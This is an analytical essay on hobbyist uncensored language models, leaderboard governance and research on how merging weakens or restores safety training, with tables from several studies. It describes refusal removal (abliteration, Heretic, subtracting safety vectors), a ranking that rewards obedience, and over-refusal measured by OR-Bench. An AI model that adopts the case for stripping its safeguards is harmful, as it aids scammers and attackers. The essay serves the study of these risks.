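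The community had no clear membership, since anyone could open an account and submit a model, and someone with a bad reputation could start again under another name. In ajibawa-2023's thread, Phil337 proposed temporarily blocking uploads from new accounts that did not belong to institutions, partly to stop people from returning under new names. The Hub limited how often newcomers could post, which made it harder for them to report models. SussForcedCommentEdits couldn't comment on an existing discussion but could file a formal report, and so reported the leaderboard itself.

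Monitoring was the condition that held best. Users had a direct interest in catching inflated scores, and some of them knew the models' family trees well. But they wasted much of their effort because their tools were poor. kno10 complained that the Hub had no working search for earlier reports. One piece of evidence about MistralTrix's ancestors was in a screenshot, so searching the page for the model's name did not find it. distantquant's *Flagging "udkai/Garrulus" for intentional Winogrande contamination* was the third report about that model. adamo1139 believed that authors were not notified when their models were flagged, and planned to tell them individually.

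Sanctions were only partly graduated. A user could start with a polite request on a model's page and go to the maintainers if that failed, but the maintainers imposed much the same penalty for training on test questions, hiding a parent model or forgetting a tag. They did remove flags for missing tags once authors added the tags. Phil337's proposal for upload bans that grew longer with each offence would have come closer to Ostrom's condition.

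Dispute resolution was free, and model makers could win an appeal, as Saltlux did. But producing technical evidence could cost money. fblgit estimated that repeating the test on Saltlux's model would take a few hours on two H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips. The process was also slow because it depended on a few employees. When rishiraj asked for news of seven reported models after less than a day, Fourrier replied that Habib, who handled contamination, had Tuesdays off and would get to it when he had caught up.

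Ostrom's cases are an imperfect comparison because Hugging Face owned the leaderboard and its users could not choose or dismiss the maintainers. Users still influenced the rules, since their complaints led to the merge tag.

### Whether peers punished harmful models

Competition gave makers a reason to report contaminated models, which could lower their own models' rank, but no reason to report a model for helping someone write a scam message, since that did not lower anyone else's rank. A search of the leaderboard's discussions for complaints about harm found only one thread, in which the poster requested a new test rather than action against a model. Other threads may exist, since there were about 800 and the search tools were poor.

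In the thread *Checking for toxicity too*, from around June 2023, ronald-d-rogers asked the leaderboard's maintainers to measure how often models produced toxic text. The request followed a tweet about Falcon, the Abu Dhabi model that had recently topped the leaderboard. One user replied that a toxicity column would make deliberately uncensored models look less useful, and that people deploying a model should add their own safeguards. Another asked whose standard the test would use and dismissed safety training as "lobotomising". ronald-d-rogers suggested displaying the result without counting it towards a model's rank.

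The maintainers were more receptive. They asked for suggestions and said that a separate ranking for toxicity and bias was coming. They also explained that toxicity meant rude or prejudiced answers. Even if they had added the test, it would not have shown whether a model refused dangerous requests, such as those for help with kidnapping or bomb-making.

At least one user, maher17, complained on a model's own page, under the heading *Ethical issue(s)*, that the model was "way too uncensored" and would discuss rape and paedophilia. Someone asked whether it raised these subjects unprompted or only when asked. The exchange apparently ended there, with no sign that anyone restricted the model. Users filed other reports under the same heading about a hidden parent model, an alleged con artist and a merge with contaminated parents.

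Some people outside these threads thought open models needed more safety checks. In Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap*, Lambert proposed that popular leaderboards test for bias, fairness or alignment. Researchers had also pressured Hugging Face over GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the forum 4chan. At first, Hugging Face disabled only the tool for trying the model on its page. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT 4chan the worst AI ever*, one researcher at Cohere wanted the company to remove the weights after the model had been downloaded more than a thousand times.

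Other users worked against a developer's safety checks. Microsoft withdrew WizardLM 2 a few hours after releasing it, reportedly because its researchers had missed a required toxicity test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that people who had already downloaded the model put it back online.

Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, in *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), examined 789 models from the leaderboard's first version and found that 8.7% of their model cards described risks or limitations. After adjusting for differences such as size and team, they found that the odds of such a description were 53.4% lower for each standard deviation increase in a model's score. This would lower an 8.7% chance to about 4.3%.

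The result is consistent with competition drawing attention away from safety, but does not show that it did. Only about 69 of the models documented any risks, which is few for an analysis with more than twenty variables. Chakraborti and colleagues also included only models with known training data, which probably excluded most merges. Companies, like hobbyists, were less likely to document risks in their model cards.

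## Why hobbyists made and merged uncensored models

Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, was one of the best-known makers of uncensored models. His 2023 essay *Uncensored Models* explained why he thought such models should exist. By then he had published uncensored versions of the instruction-following model WizardLM in three sizes and of a related model, Wizard-Vicuna, in one. He adapted his method from earlier work by other people on a model called Vicuna.

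Many open models of the time refused requests because their developers had fine-tuned them on answers from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to decline some requests. Hartford gave an example from WizardLM's training data, a puzzle about a spy who must hide the message "MEET ME TONIGHT" in a list of quotations about success. The recorded answer is a refusal to help with "illegal or unethical activities, including espionage". A model trained on many such examples may learn to turn down harmless word games.

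Hartford thought OpenAI's alignment, the training that taught its model to follow certain rules and values, was "pretty good" for general purposes. He agreed with his opponents that a public chatbot should resist answering dangerous questions, and that refusals gave the company running it some legal protection. But he offered four arguments for making models without refusals.

### The owner should be in control

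Hartford's bluntest argument was that a program on his computer should do what he wants, just as his toaster, car, lighter and knife do. He didn't want a model that argued with him. He told readers they were responsible for whatever they did with the output.

This is a good argument for changing a private copy but a weaker one for publishing it, because owning a computer doesn't settle what its owner should distribute to others. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, drew a similar distinction in an interview for *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). He said determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but distributing ready-made versions on a mass scale was another matter.

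Uncensored models may pose the greatest risk to people who never chose to use them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes earlier research showing that cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on these models. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, describes two cases. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to use AI for scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic, a program that removes refusals automatically. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an uncensored model to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower.

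The victims of image models are easier to identify. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that after another site banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses, users moved thousands of them to the Hub.

Nobody knows how much uncensored language models add to this kind of harm. They run on people's own computers, where developers can't see the requests, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. A boast in a chat room doesn't show that the model's answer was accurate, or that the user couldn't have found the same information elsewhere.

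Hartford also asked GPT-4 to rebut his essay and published the result. *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models* includes the objection that AI, unlike a toaster, can affect society far beyond its owner. He then asked for a defence of the essay, and the reply compared models with cars. People can misuse a car, but society sets rules for driving instead of banning it. The comparison helps his critics at least as much as it helps him, because drivers need licences and cars need number plates, while downloading a model requires neither.

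Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, also pointed out that a model, unlike an ordinary tool such as a knife, can encourage its user. He told NPR that some models without refusals respond to a bomb plot with bubbly enthusiasm, and he worried about the effect on an isolated person.

### Different groups want different values

Hartford's second argument was that ChatGPT reflected American popular culture, American law and progressive politics. He wrote that Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims all deserved their own models, and that even if there were one correct alignment, there was no reason it should be OpenAI's.

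Some refusals restrict political speech. SpeechMap, a project that tracks how models handle requests for help with controversial speech, reports that some models avoid criticising certain governments and others resist helping with satire or protest. As more people use models to write and search, such refusals could affect what they find easy to say.

However, this argument supports offering models with different refusals rather than removing refusals altogether. Democrats and Republicans may want different answers about abortion, but few in either party want a model that helps a stranger defraud their parents. A harder case, raised in the text from GPT-4, is that a hate group is also an interest group and would get its own model.

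Hartford had tried to remove biased answers from the training data as well as refusals. A reader asked how he could recognise bias, and whether he would be replacing one bias with his own. As that question suggests, the word "uncensored" is not fully accurate, since someone still has to decide which answers to leave out.

### Fiction and research need unpleasant material

Many models refused to help write about rape, torture or murder, although novels often include them, as Hartford illustrated with *Game of Thrones*. He also defended erotic role-play as a legal use, and argued that wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one. One reader dismissed his essay as an excuse for erotic role-play, but Hartford had openly listed that use among his reasons.

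Uncensored models also have professional uses. Hunter told NPR that law enforcement might use a modified model to simulate terrorist attacks. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, a company now sells access to such models partly so that security teams can imitate attackers. The AI safety expert Andrew Yoon compared the models to sociopaths and predicted that people would use them for harm.

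The best reply to Hartford is that a developer can reduce unnecessary refusals without removing all refusals. Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* describes a benchmark that separately measures how often a model wrongly refuses harmless prompts that sound sensitive and how often it wrongly answers toxic ones. A model that refuses nothing gets a perfect score on the harmless prompts and zero on the toxic ones.

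In 2023 a hobbyist would have found this balance hard to achieve, because deciding case by case what a model should refuse takes much more work than leaving refusals out altogether. That explains why hobbyists left them out, which may do little harm when the user is a novelist working alone. Hartford's example of the curious bomb researcher is harder to defend, because a curious person and a bomber can type the same question.

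### Safety as a layer that others can add

Hartford's last argument, a technical one, was that developers need an unaligned model to build on. He wanted "composable alignment", in which they start with a model that follows instructions without refusing and then add whatever rules suit their users. A school, for example, could add strict rules, while a crime writer could add very few.

Adding rules to an uncensored model can work for a company that runs a service, because it controls the finished system. The company in SC Media's report offers customers a moderation layer for adding their own safeguards. But when the model is a free download, each user decides whether to add rules, and a scammer won't. Hartford also overstated the need for an unaligned starting point, since anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it towards different rules, even if its old refusals make that harder.

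### Dolphin, role-play and "merge fuel"

Hartford later made Dolphin, a series of uncensored fine-tunes that became popular for merging. One of them, dolphin-2.1-mistral-7b, was easy to combine with most of the leading 7B merges because it used the same base model.

404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI* reported that the venture capital firm had given Hartford a grant of undisclosed size, as one of several open-source developers it wanted to free from the pressure to make a profit. The article criticised the firm for funding a model that would tell people how to kill themselves. Hartford's argument about ownership doesn't address the fact that a model can also harm its user.

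Many hobbyists merged models for role-play, in which a user writes a story with the model or talks to a character it plays. Gryphe, who made MythoMax, and Undi95, also known as Undi, were among the best known. Refusals are especially disruptive in role-play because they break the scene, as when a villain threatens the hero and the next line is an apology from an AI assistant. A merge can inherit a parent model's tendency to refuse, so hobbyists who wanted a model that would reliably continue a story had a practical reason to choose parents that seldom refused.

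Role-play authors also published models that they didn't expect anyone to chat with. Undi used a separate Hub account, MergeFuel, for models made "only with the goal of being merged". The account lists 11, most of them last updated between December 2023 and April 2024. They include Mistral-11B-v0.2, several models with around 120 billion parameters, and two mixtures called Plap-8x13B and BigPlap-8x20B. Undi told visitors to "do whatever haha". Undi had checked that the models ran, but warned that they needed further merging or training.

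The account's description shows how far hobbyists had divided up the work. One person could make a component, a second could merge it and a third could write the character that a user talked to, so each could reasonably think of the final result as somebody else's model. The description doesn't mention refusals, so it isn't evidence that all 11 models were uncensored.

### What the Open LLM Leaderboard contributed

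Hartford's reasons for removing refusals had no obvious connection to competition for rank. His essay mentions neither the leaderboard nor benchmark scores. People also kept making uncensored models after the leaderboard closed in March 2025, so they evidently didn't need the ranking as a motive. NPR reported that one common type of uncensored model on the Hub grew roughly tenfold in number between 2024 and May 2026.

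The leaderboard could still have helped uncensored models spread, because its scores did not measure refusals. An author might have used an uncensored parent model such as Dolphin for its test results, without wanting or noticing its other behaviour.

In ajibawa-2023's thread about separating merges from other models, Phil337 recommended improving overall performance by combining good fine-tunes whose weaknesses didn't overlap, and named Dolphin as one possible parent. This is some evidence for the idea that people chose Dolphin for its abilities as well as its lack of refusals, but Phil337 was describing a general recipe and didn't name a particular merge or say where one had ranked.

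The user in the same thread who wanted to look up Dolphin's descendants considered uncensored ancestry desirable. Neither comment identifies a high-ranking merge whose author didn't know it had an uncensored parent. This could easily have happened, especially after several rounds of merging, but the thread doesn't prove that it did.

### The UGI leaderboard

Users who wanted uncensored models built their own ranking. The *UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) Leaderboard* started in about March 2024 and belongs to a Hub user called DontPlanToEnd. Its project page had 138 likes in June 2024. Two years later DontPlanToEnd's profile showed about 1,810, and users were still asking for tests of new models, including ordinary models from large companies.

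To do well on the UGI test, a model has to be both willing and able to answer. The maintainer explained the two smaller scores in a reply to Hampetiudo in *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10*. The willingness score, W/10, uses the questions that best separate models that answer from models that refuse. The intelligence score, I/10, uses the questions on which results best track a model's size. Both sets of questions come from the full UGI test, but the UGI score isn't simply the average of W/10 and I/10.

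At first, the maintainer typed the questions into each model by hand. *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions* announced an automated system and the removal of all multiple-choice questions. It also proposed testing willingness twice, once with no special instructions and once after telling the model to be uncensored. Results from a political questionnaire would appear separately and would not affect the UGI score. The Open LLM Leaderboard, by contrast, had no score for refusals.

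One user gave willingness even more weight. darkc0de, in *UGI Index*, wanted a model to be knowledgeable, intelligent, good at writing and, "most importantly", obedient to the user. The index combines the scores like this:

index = (3 × UGI + 2 × intelligence + writing) × willingness

Suppose one model scores 50 for UGI, 40 for intelligence and 40 for writing, which gives 270 before multiplying by willingness. Another scores 40, 30 and 30, which gives 210. If the first scores 5 out of ten for willingness and the second scores 9, their totals become 1,350 and 1,890. The weaker model scores higher because it refuses less, and a model with zero willingness would get a total of zero regardless of its other scores.

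The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point complained that public leaderboards rank models' capabilities within hours of release, while developers measure safety privately and don't have to publish the results. Its paper *Guardrails Under Test* proposes remedies that include public safety benchmarks built by specialists. The UGI leaderboard does measure refusals publicly, but it treats them as a defect. Its willingness score could attract role-players to a model and warn cautious companies away from it. But the score can't replace a safety test unless it separates harmful requests from harmless ones, as OR-Bench does.

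Hobbyists also check uncensored models for poor workmanship. The 2026 audit *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* compared uncensored versions of one of Google's small models. The most popular version, with 796,331 downloads, had lost the most ability, including 20.9 percentage points on the mathematics test GSM8K. It complied with only 72% of the harmful requests in a test, which the audit counted as a defect. The audit also identified four groups of models with identical weights under different names. People had made similar complaints about the quality and originality of merges.

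### How open-source developers think about responsibility

Similar attitudes existed in open-source projects before the Open LLM Leaderboard. *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 11 people involved in a project that makes deepfakes, videos in which software replaces one person's face with another's. The people most at risk were again outsiders. A 2019 study cited in the paper found that 96% of deepfakes online were pornography made without the subject's consent.

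The participants gave several reasons why they couldn't, or shouldn't, control what users did:

- **Freedom to use the software.** The free software movement calls the right to run a program for any purpose "Freedom 0". The project's licence guaranteed it, and leaders spoke of this as a limit on what they could do, although one of them had helped choose the licence.
- **Inevitability.** Other face-swapping programs already existed, so participants thought that stopping work would change nothing.
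- **Neutral tools.** One compared the project to a paint manufacturer, which isn't to blame for an offensive painting.
- **Easy removal of safeguards.** Anyone could delete a filter from the code. Leaders also feared that users would move to a copy of the project with no ethical rules at all.

Some participants doubted parts of this reasoning. One thought a filter would stop many people because only skilled programmers could remove it, and those who wanted abusive pornography often had little interest in how the software worked. Woodward made much the same point about uncensored models, saying that an obstacle can reduce harm even if experts can get past it.

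The software developer Coraline Ada Ehmke has asked whether justifications like these are "comforting fictions". Hartford used at least three of them. He compared models to knives and lighters, said open source was about letting people choose, and wrote that even Google knew uncensored models were inevitable. Widder and colleagues published their study a year before the Open LLM Leaderboard opened, so hobbyists could reach this way of thinking without competing for rank.

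Yet the deepfake project enforced some rules about harm. Its leaders couldn't stop people from using the software, but they published a statement against unethical uses and refused to help anyone making pornography. Anyone who even discussed such material on the project's chat server was banned immediately.

They acted partly for moral reasons and partly to protect the project's reputation. Google had removed it from search results and GitHub had put its page behind a login, and one leader said the public statement was a response. The rules also had limits. Another leader sometimes saw from crash reports that people were making pornography, but he tried not to look because the reports helped him improve the program.

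Makers of uncensored models had less of this power. A deepfake beginner might need hours of help from the project's forum, but someone who downloads a finished language model can usually start using it right away. Merge authors also had no single project that could ban them. Some makers could still have refused to help with plainly harmful uses, and platforms could have pressured them as Google and GitHub pressured the deepfake developers.

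Widder and colleagues make a distinction that helps explain why the merging community caught contamination more readily than harm. Some harms come from how a developer built a system, such as biased training data or malicious code hidden in a program. Open-source developers are good at finding these because they can inspect one another's work. Other harms come from how people use a system that works as intended, and developers can't find these by inspecting the code.

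Contaminated training data is a fault in how a developer built a model, and critics could trace it through a merge's ancestry. But a model card wouldn't show that a stranger was using the model to write scam messages, and replacing a parent model wouldn't fix a merge that worked as its author intended. Visibility may be only part of the explanation, since hobbyists were also competing for leaderboard rank.

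The study is limited evidence about merging. Widder and colleagues chose this project because its members were unusually willing to discuss ethics, and they warned against generalising from it to all open-source communities. How people explain their conduct in interviews may also differ from how they behave.

### Weidmann and Arditi in 2026

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, makes a case similar to Hartford's. He calls safety training "censorship", and in November 2026 he told Stokel-Walker that removing it only "turns a model into an answering machine". In May he had told NPR that criminals use AI models because models are tools, much like search engines. Hunter's observation about models that cheer on a bomb plot counts against this description, because search engines don't praise a user's plans.

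Weidmann's other argument is about power, which Hartford had raised only when he objected to OpenAI's values becoming everyone's. Weidmann told Michigan Public that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He argued that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever. He was therefore working to keep Heretic available even if platforms took down the models made with it.

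The worry is reasonable, because a company can use its own model without the restrictions it places on customers. Uncensored open models narrow that gap but don't close it, since the best open models are still some months behind the best closed ones. They also give the same abilities to criminals as to dissidents. A dissident needs a model that will discuss politics freely, but usually not one that will write ransomware.

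Andrew Arditi was less certain. In 2024 he and his colleagues published research on how models come to refuse requests, which became part of the scientific basis for removing refusals. When Stokel-Walker asked him about the models that followed, he said, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

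## What merging does to a model's safety training

Makers of uncensored models removed refusals on purpose, but a merge can also lose them without its author noticing, because merging formulas don't distinguish the changes made by safety training from any others. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues gave an early warning of this in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024). They tested several popular merging methods and found that a merged model could inherit a parent model's tendency to comply with harmful requests along with its expertise.

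To fix this, they treated refusal as one more skill for the merged model to learn. They generated examples of harmful requests with suitable responses, along with questions from each parent's field, and used both in merging methods that set each parent's share from examples. Such a method can produce a mixture that loses a little mathematical ability but keeps most of the refusals. But it can't make the merged model refuse requests that none of its parents would refuse, and it only helps an author who wants the model to refuse.

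The paper appeared on 20 June 2024, six months after merges such as trinity-v1 had topped the 7B ranking, so the hobbyists who made those merges couldn't have read it beforehand. Later experiments suggest that its subtitle overstates the effect of one unsafe parent model. Such a parent sometimes makes a merge unsafe and sometimes barely affects it, depending on what the other parent learned and how far training moved each of them from their shared starting point.

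### When both parents refuse

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, fine-tuned Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct five times, on data meant to make it more helpful, honest, harmless or a combination of these. They merged the five resulting models using twelve existing methods and one of their own, then repeated the process with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The table shows scores on Salad-Bench, a safety benchmark where higher scores are safer.

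| | Original chat model | The five parents | The thirteen merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.2 | 89.8 to 92.4 | 88.0 to 92.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.1 | 74.8 to 85.4 | 80.1 to 84.4 |

Every Mistral merge was safer than the original chat model, and the worst Llama merge lost only about three points in safety. That merge had the best OR-Bench score of any Llama merge, 70.0 compared with 27.0 for the original, apparently because it refused fewer harmless requests. Some of its lost safety may therefore have come from reducing needless caution.

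The Mistral result needs a qualification because, according to *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), Mistral trained its chat model to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. The top 7B merges of early 2024 generally descended from Mistral 7B, so many of them had little safety training to lose. If they refused requests at all, they may have learned to do so from ChatGPT's answers in fine-tuning data, which was Hartford's complaint about WizardLM.

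### When only one parent refuses

In July 2026, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues tried to combine two safety skills by merging models (*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*). They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google, to grade medical prompts from 0 to 3 by how harmful they were. They fine-tuned another to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past a model's defences. They then merged the two in equal shares, using each of four common methods.

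| Model | Correct harm grades | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Harm grader | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refuser | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear merge | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP merge | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The grader almost never refused anything, yet merging it with the refuser lowered resistance to attacks by at most seven points. The merged model nearly lost the ability to grade. Guessing among four grades would give 25%, so scores below 1% suggest that it had mostly stopped producing grades.

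Choudhary and colleagues traced the lopsided result to the size of the changes each fine-tune had made. The refuser had trained on about 262,000 examples and the grader on about 9,000, and the refuser's changes were four to five times larger in every layer. The two sets of changes were almost perpendicular, so they weren't simply cancelling each other out. Where they pushed a weight in opposite directions, the merged weight usually moved in the direction of the larger change. If one model raises a weight by 0.005 and the other lowers it by 0.001, averaging them raises it by 0.002. The sign vote in TIES chose the refuser's direction in 73.5% of the conflicts.

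To test this explanation, the researchers trained a new refuser on only 9,000 examples. By itself it refused 77.0% of attacks. The linear merge refused 58.8%, the TIES merge 69.2%, and the DARE-TIES merge, which had kept the most refusals in the first run, 29.2%. Harm grading still didn't recover, reaching 20.0% with DARE-TIES and no more than 10.5% with the others, so the amount of data wasn't the whole explanation. The experiment covers one pair of fine-tunes of one very small model.

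The merges were much harder than the original chat model to trick into helping with something harmful, but they also refused between 19% and 27% of harmless prompts, compared with about 7% for the original. A high refusal rate is therefore not the same as good judgement, and a role-player would find such a merge more annoying than the original.

The grader had learned to do a different job and so didn't refuse, whereas hobbyists' uncensored parents had learned to comply. Such a parent could weaken a merge's refusals in two ways. If its maker fine-tuned a raw base model and left refusals out of the data, averaging would dilute the other parent's safety training. If its maker trained a chat model to stop refusing, some of its changes would directly oppose that training. The size of the changes should matter in both cases, so a lightly trained uncensored parent might do little harm to a model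 with strong refusals. This inference would fit both Hammoud's warning and Choudhary's result, but neither study measured refusals in the merges that hobbyists had put on the leaderboard.

### When one parent is the raw base model

Some people merge a chat model with the base model it came from. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, did this because chat models tend to be overconfident, giving wrong answers with nearly as much certainty as right ones. The merged models were less overconfident than the chat models and sometimes more accurate than either parent.

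They also tested how merging affected safety, using Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They made nine merges of each, raising the chat model's share from 10% to 90%, and ran two tests. ToxiGen concerns hateful statements, and a higher score is safer. WMDP tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so a lower score is safer.

| Share of chat model | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Qwen: ToxiGen | Qwen: WMDP |
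|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 70% | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% (chat) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Hazardous knowledge barely changed, which makes sense because a model learns most of its facts in pretraining and both parents had the same pretraining. The ToxiGen scores fell sharply as soon as the mixture included any of the base model. With only 10% from the base, Gemma lost 65% of what chat training had added to its ToxiGen score, but less than 2% of what chat training had added on IFEval, the test of following exact instructions.

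Neither test asks a model to help with anything harmful, so the drop doesn't show that the merges refuse less often. Hu and colleagues call ToxiGen a measure of generative toxicity, but in the Evaluation Harness, the software they used, the test asks a model to answer yes or no to whether a given statement is hateful. If they ran that version, the drop shows that the merges became worse at recognising hate speech. Gemma's score stays within 0.1 points of 43.2 until the chat model's share passes 50%, as it would if the model were giving the same answer to nearly every statement.

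### Does the base model set a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues argue that these losses matter less than they seem. The base model is already public, so anyone who wants a model without safety training can download it. Merging a chat model with its base only moves it back towards that public model. They call the base a "Safety Floor" and conclude that any such merge is "inherently at least as safe" as the base.

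Hu and colleagues' own results don't quite support this. All nine Qwen merges scored below the Qwen base on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. All nine Gemma merges scored higher than both parents on WMDP, by up to 2.4 points over the higher-scoring parent. These differences are small and some may be due to chance, but merging doesn't guarantee a score between those of the parents. Their main finding, that merges can be more accurate than either parent, depends on this.

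A more serious objection is that a raw base model is hard to use. The Gemma base followed the instructions in 19.4% of IFEval's prompts and solved 16.3% of the hardest competition problems in the mathematics test. The merge with 90% of the chat model scored 76.2% and 55.1%. A scammer who asked the base for a convincing letter from a bank might get a list of similar requests or a rambling web page. A merge that had lost its refusals but kept the chat model's skills would write the letter, so it would be more dangerous than either parent, even if it refused as often as the base.

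*Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a lower refusal rate is necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability. The user darkc0de's ranking of uncensored models reflected the same idea by multiplying a model's abilities by its willingness to answer. Hu and colleagues compare models only on safety tests, so their floor does not account for ability.

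Base models also refuse more than their reputation suggests. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports refusals from Qwen's pretrained models, and *MLLMEraser* (2025) gives an example of the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B declining to write a fake product review. The floor on refusals for merges with the base may therefore be a little higher than it looks. A merge with an uncensored parent could still fall below it, because that parent may have learned to answer requests that the base would sometimes refuse.

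The argument is stronger if the merge is compared with the best uncensored model already available. Hartford and others had shown that one person could turn an open base model into an assistant that followed instructions and rarely refused. Once such a model is public, a merge of similar ability that accidentally loses its refusals gives a determined criminal very little that they couldn't already get. This is still a weaker defence than a floor, because it depends on how capable the existing uncensored models are. It also doesn't help someone who downloads a merge believing that it still has its parent's safety training.

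### Merging as a repair

Merging can also restore refusals. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of four chat models separately on school mathematics and on medical questions. The share of harmful answers rose in all eight cases, even though the data was harmless. Llama-2-7B-Chat's share on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, rose from 5.0% to 27.8% after fine-tuning on mathematics.

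The simplest repair is to merge the whole fine-tuned model with the original chat model. SafeMERGE changes only the layers that seem to have lost their safety training:

1. For each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's. The difference stands for what safety training changed.
2. Measure how closely the new fine-tuning's changes line up with that difference, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way.
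3. If the result is below a threshold, usually between 0.6 and 0.8, mix the layer's changes with those from a version of the model trained on safety examples. Leave the other layers alone.

Making the safety version takes at most 2,500 public examples, and people can reuse it for other fine-tunes of the same model. The merging can run without a graphics card. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HexPhi is another set of harmful requests, and the score on both sets is the percentage of answers that a separate model classified as unsafe.

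| Test | Original chat model | After fine-tuning | Whole-model merge | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.8 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| IFEval | 78.3 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 78.3 |
| MMLU | 63.1 | 62.8 | 62.3 | 63.2 |
| DirectHarm (lower is safer) | 11.3 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 |
| HexPhi (lower is safer) | 7.9 | 14.7 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

Even the simple merge removed most of the damage here and kept most of the new mathematical skill. It did less well with Qwen-2.5-7B, where it cut harmful answers on DirectHarm from 22.1% to 17.7% but lowered the GSM8K score from 77.0 to 65.7. SafeMERGE avoided that loss, but Djuhera and colleagues appear to have chosen its threshold using the same tests they report, which would make it look somewhat better than it is. The first step is also crude, because the difference between a chat model and its base includes everything the chat model learned about conversation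 as well as its refusals.

An earlier method, MergeAlign, adds two task vectors to the base model, one from a specialist model and one from the chat model. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2024) tested it on medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B. The tests used 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails dataset and 659 written by people to provoke bad behaviour. Both merges matched the chat model's safety with little loss of specialist knowledge. SLERP merges of the same models scored about 10% lower on safety.

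The researchers suggest that interference between the models' weights may explain SLERP's lower score. A simpler explanation is that MergeAlign keeps the chat model's changes at full strength, whereas an equal SLERP merge of two similar models keeps about half of them. If so, halving the safety training lowered the safety score by only about a tenth. Choudhary's linear merge also halved the refuser's changes and still refused 81.1% of attacks, down from 88.0%. These results make it less likely that Hu's merges had lost nearly all their refusals, regardless of how their ToxiGen scores changed.

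MergeAlign didn't always work. With Qwen models, it made a programming model safer with little loss in performance, but it made a mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics. The researchers thought that mathematical reasoning might be especially sensitive to small changes in the weights, which explains the drop in mathematical ability better than the drop in safety. Hobbyists often merged mathematics models to raise their GSM8K scores, so they couldn't have assumed that adding a safe chat model would make the result safe.

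Song and Zheng point out that subtracting a safety task vector, instead of adding it, can recover a model without safety training. Removing a model's refusals takes the same files and much the same skill as restoring them.

### What a hobbyist could have tested

A hobbyist in late 2023 had no studies of merging and safety to consult, but could have checked a merge directly. Researchers had published prompts for provoking harmful answers in 2022 and BeaverTails in 2023. XSTest, also from 2023, mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that merely sound unsafe, so it catches both lost refusals and needless ones. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, later made safety one of five skills in a benchmark for merged models. Their list shows how small some of the tests are:

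| Test | Prompts |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 410 |
| XSTest | 450 |
| WildGuardTest | 1,730 |
| DoAnythingNow | 15,140 |

A hobbyist could run all 450 XSTest prompts on a consumer graphics card in about half an hour. This assumes the card generates 50 tokens a second and the hobbyist stops each answer after 200 tokens, since a refusal usually comes in the first sentence (450 × 200 / 50 = 1,800 seconds). Labonne's automerger already ran other benchmarks on a rented consumer card for every merge it made.

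A smaller test would have been enough to catch a large loss. If a parent refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and the merge refuses 60, the difference is 30 points, with a standard error of about 6:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.057

A hobbyist could read a hundred of a merged model's short answers in an evening, but this wouldn't show whether the answers were accurate enough to be dangerous or whether the model would refuse a disguised harmful request. Testing only the parent models wouldn't be enough either, because different merging methods can give quite different results from the same two parents, and a malicious author can build a parent that makes its merges unsafe.

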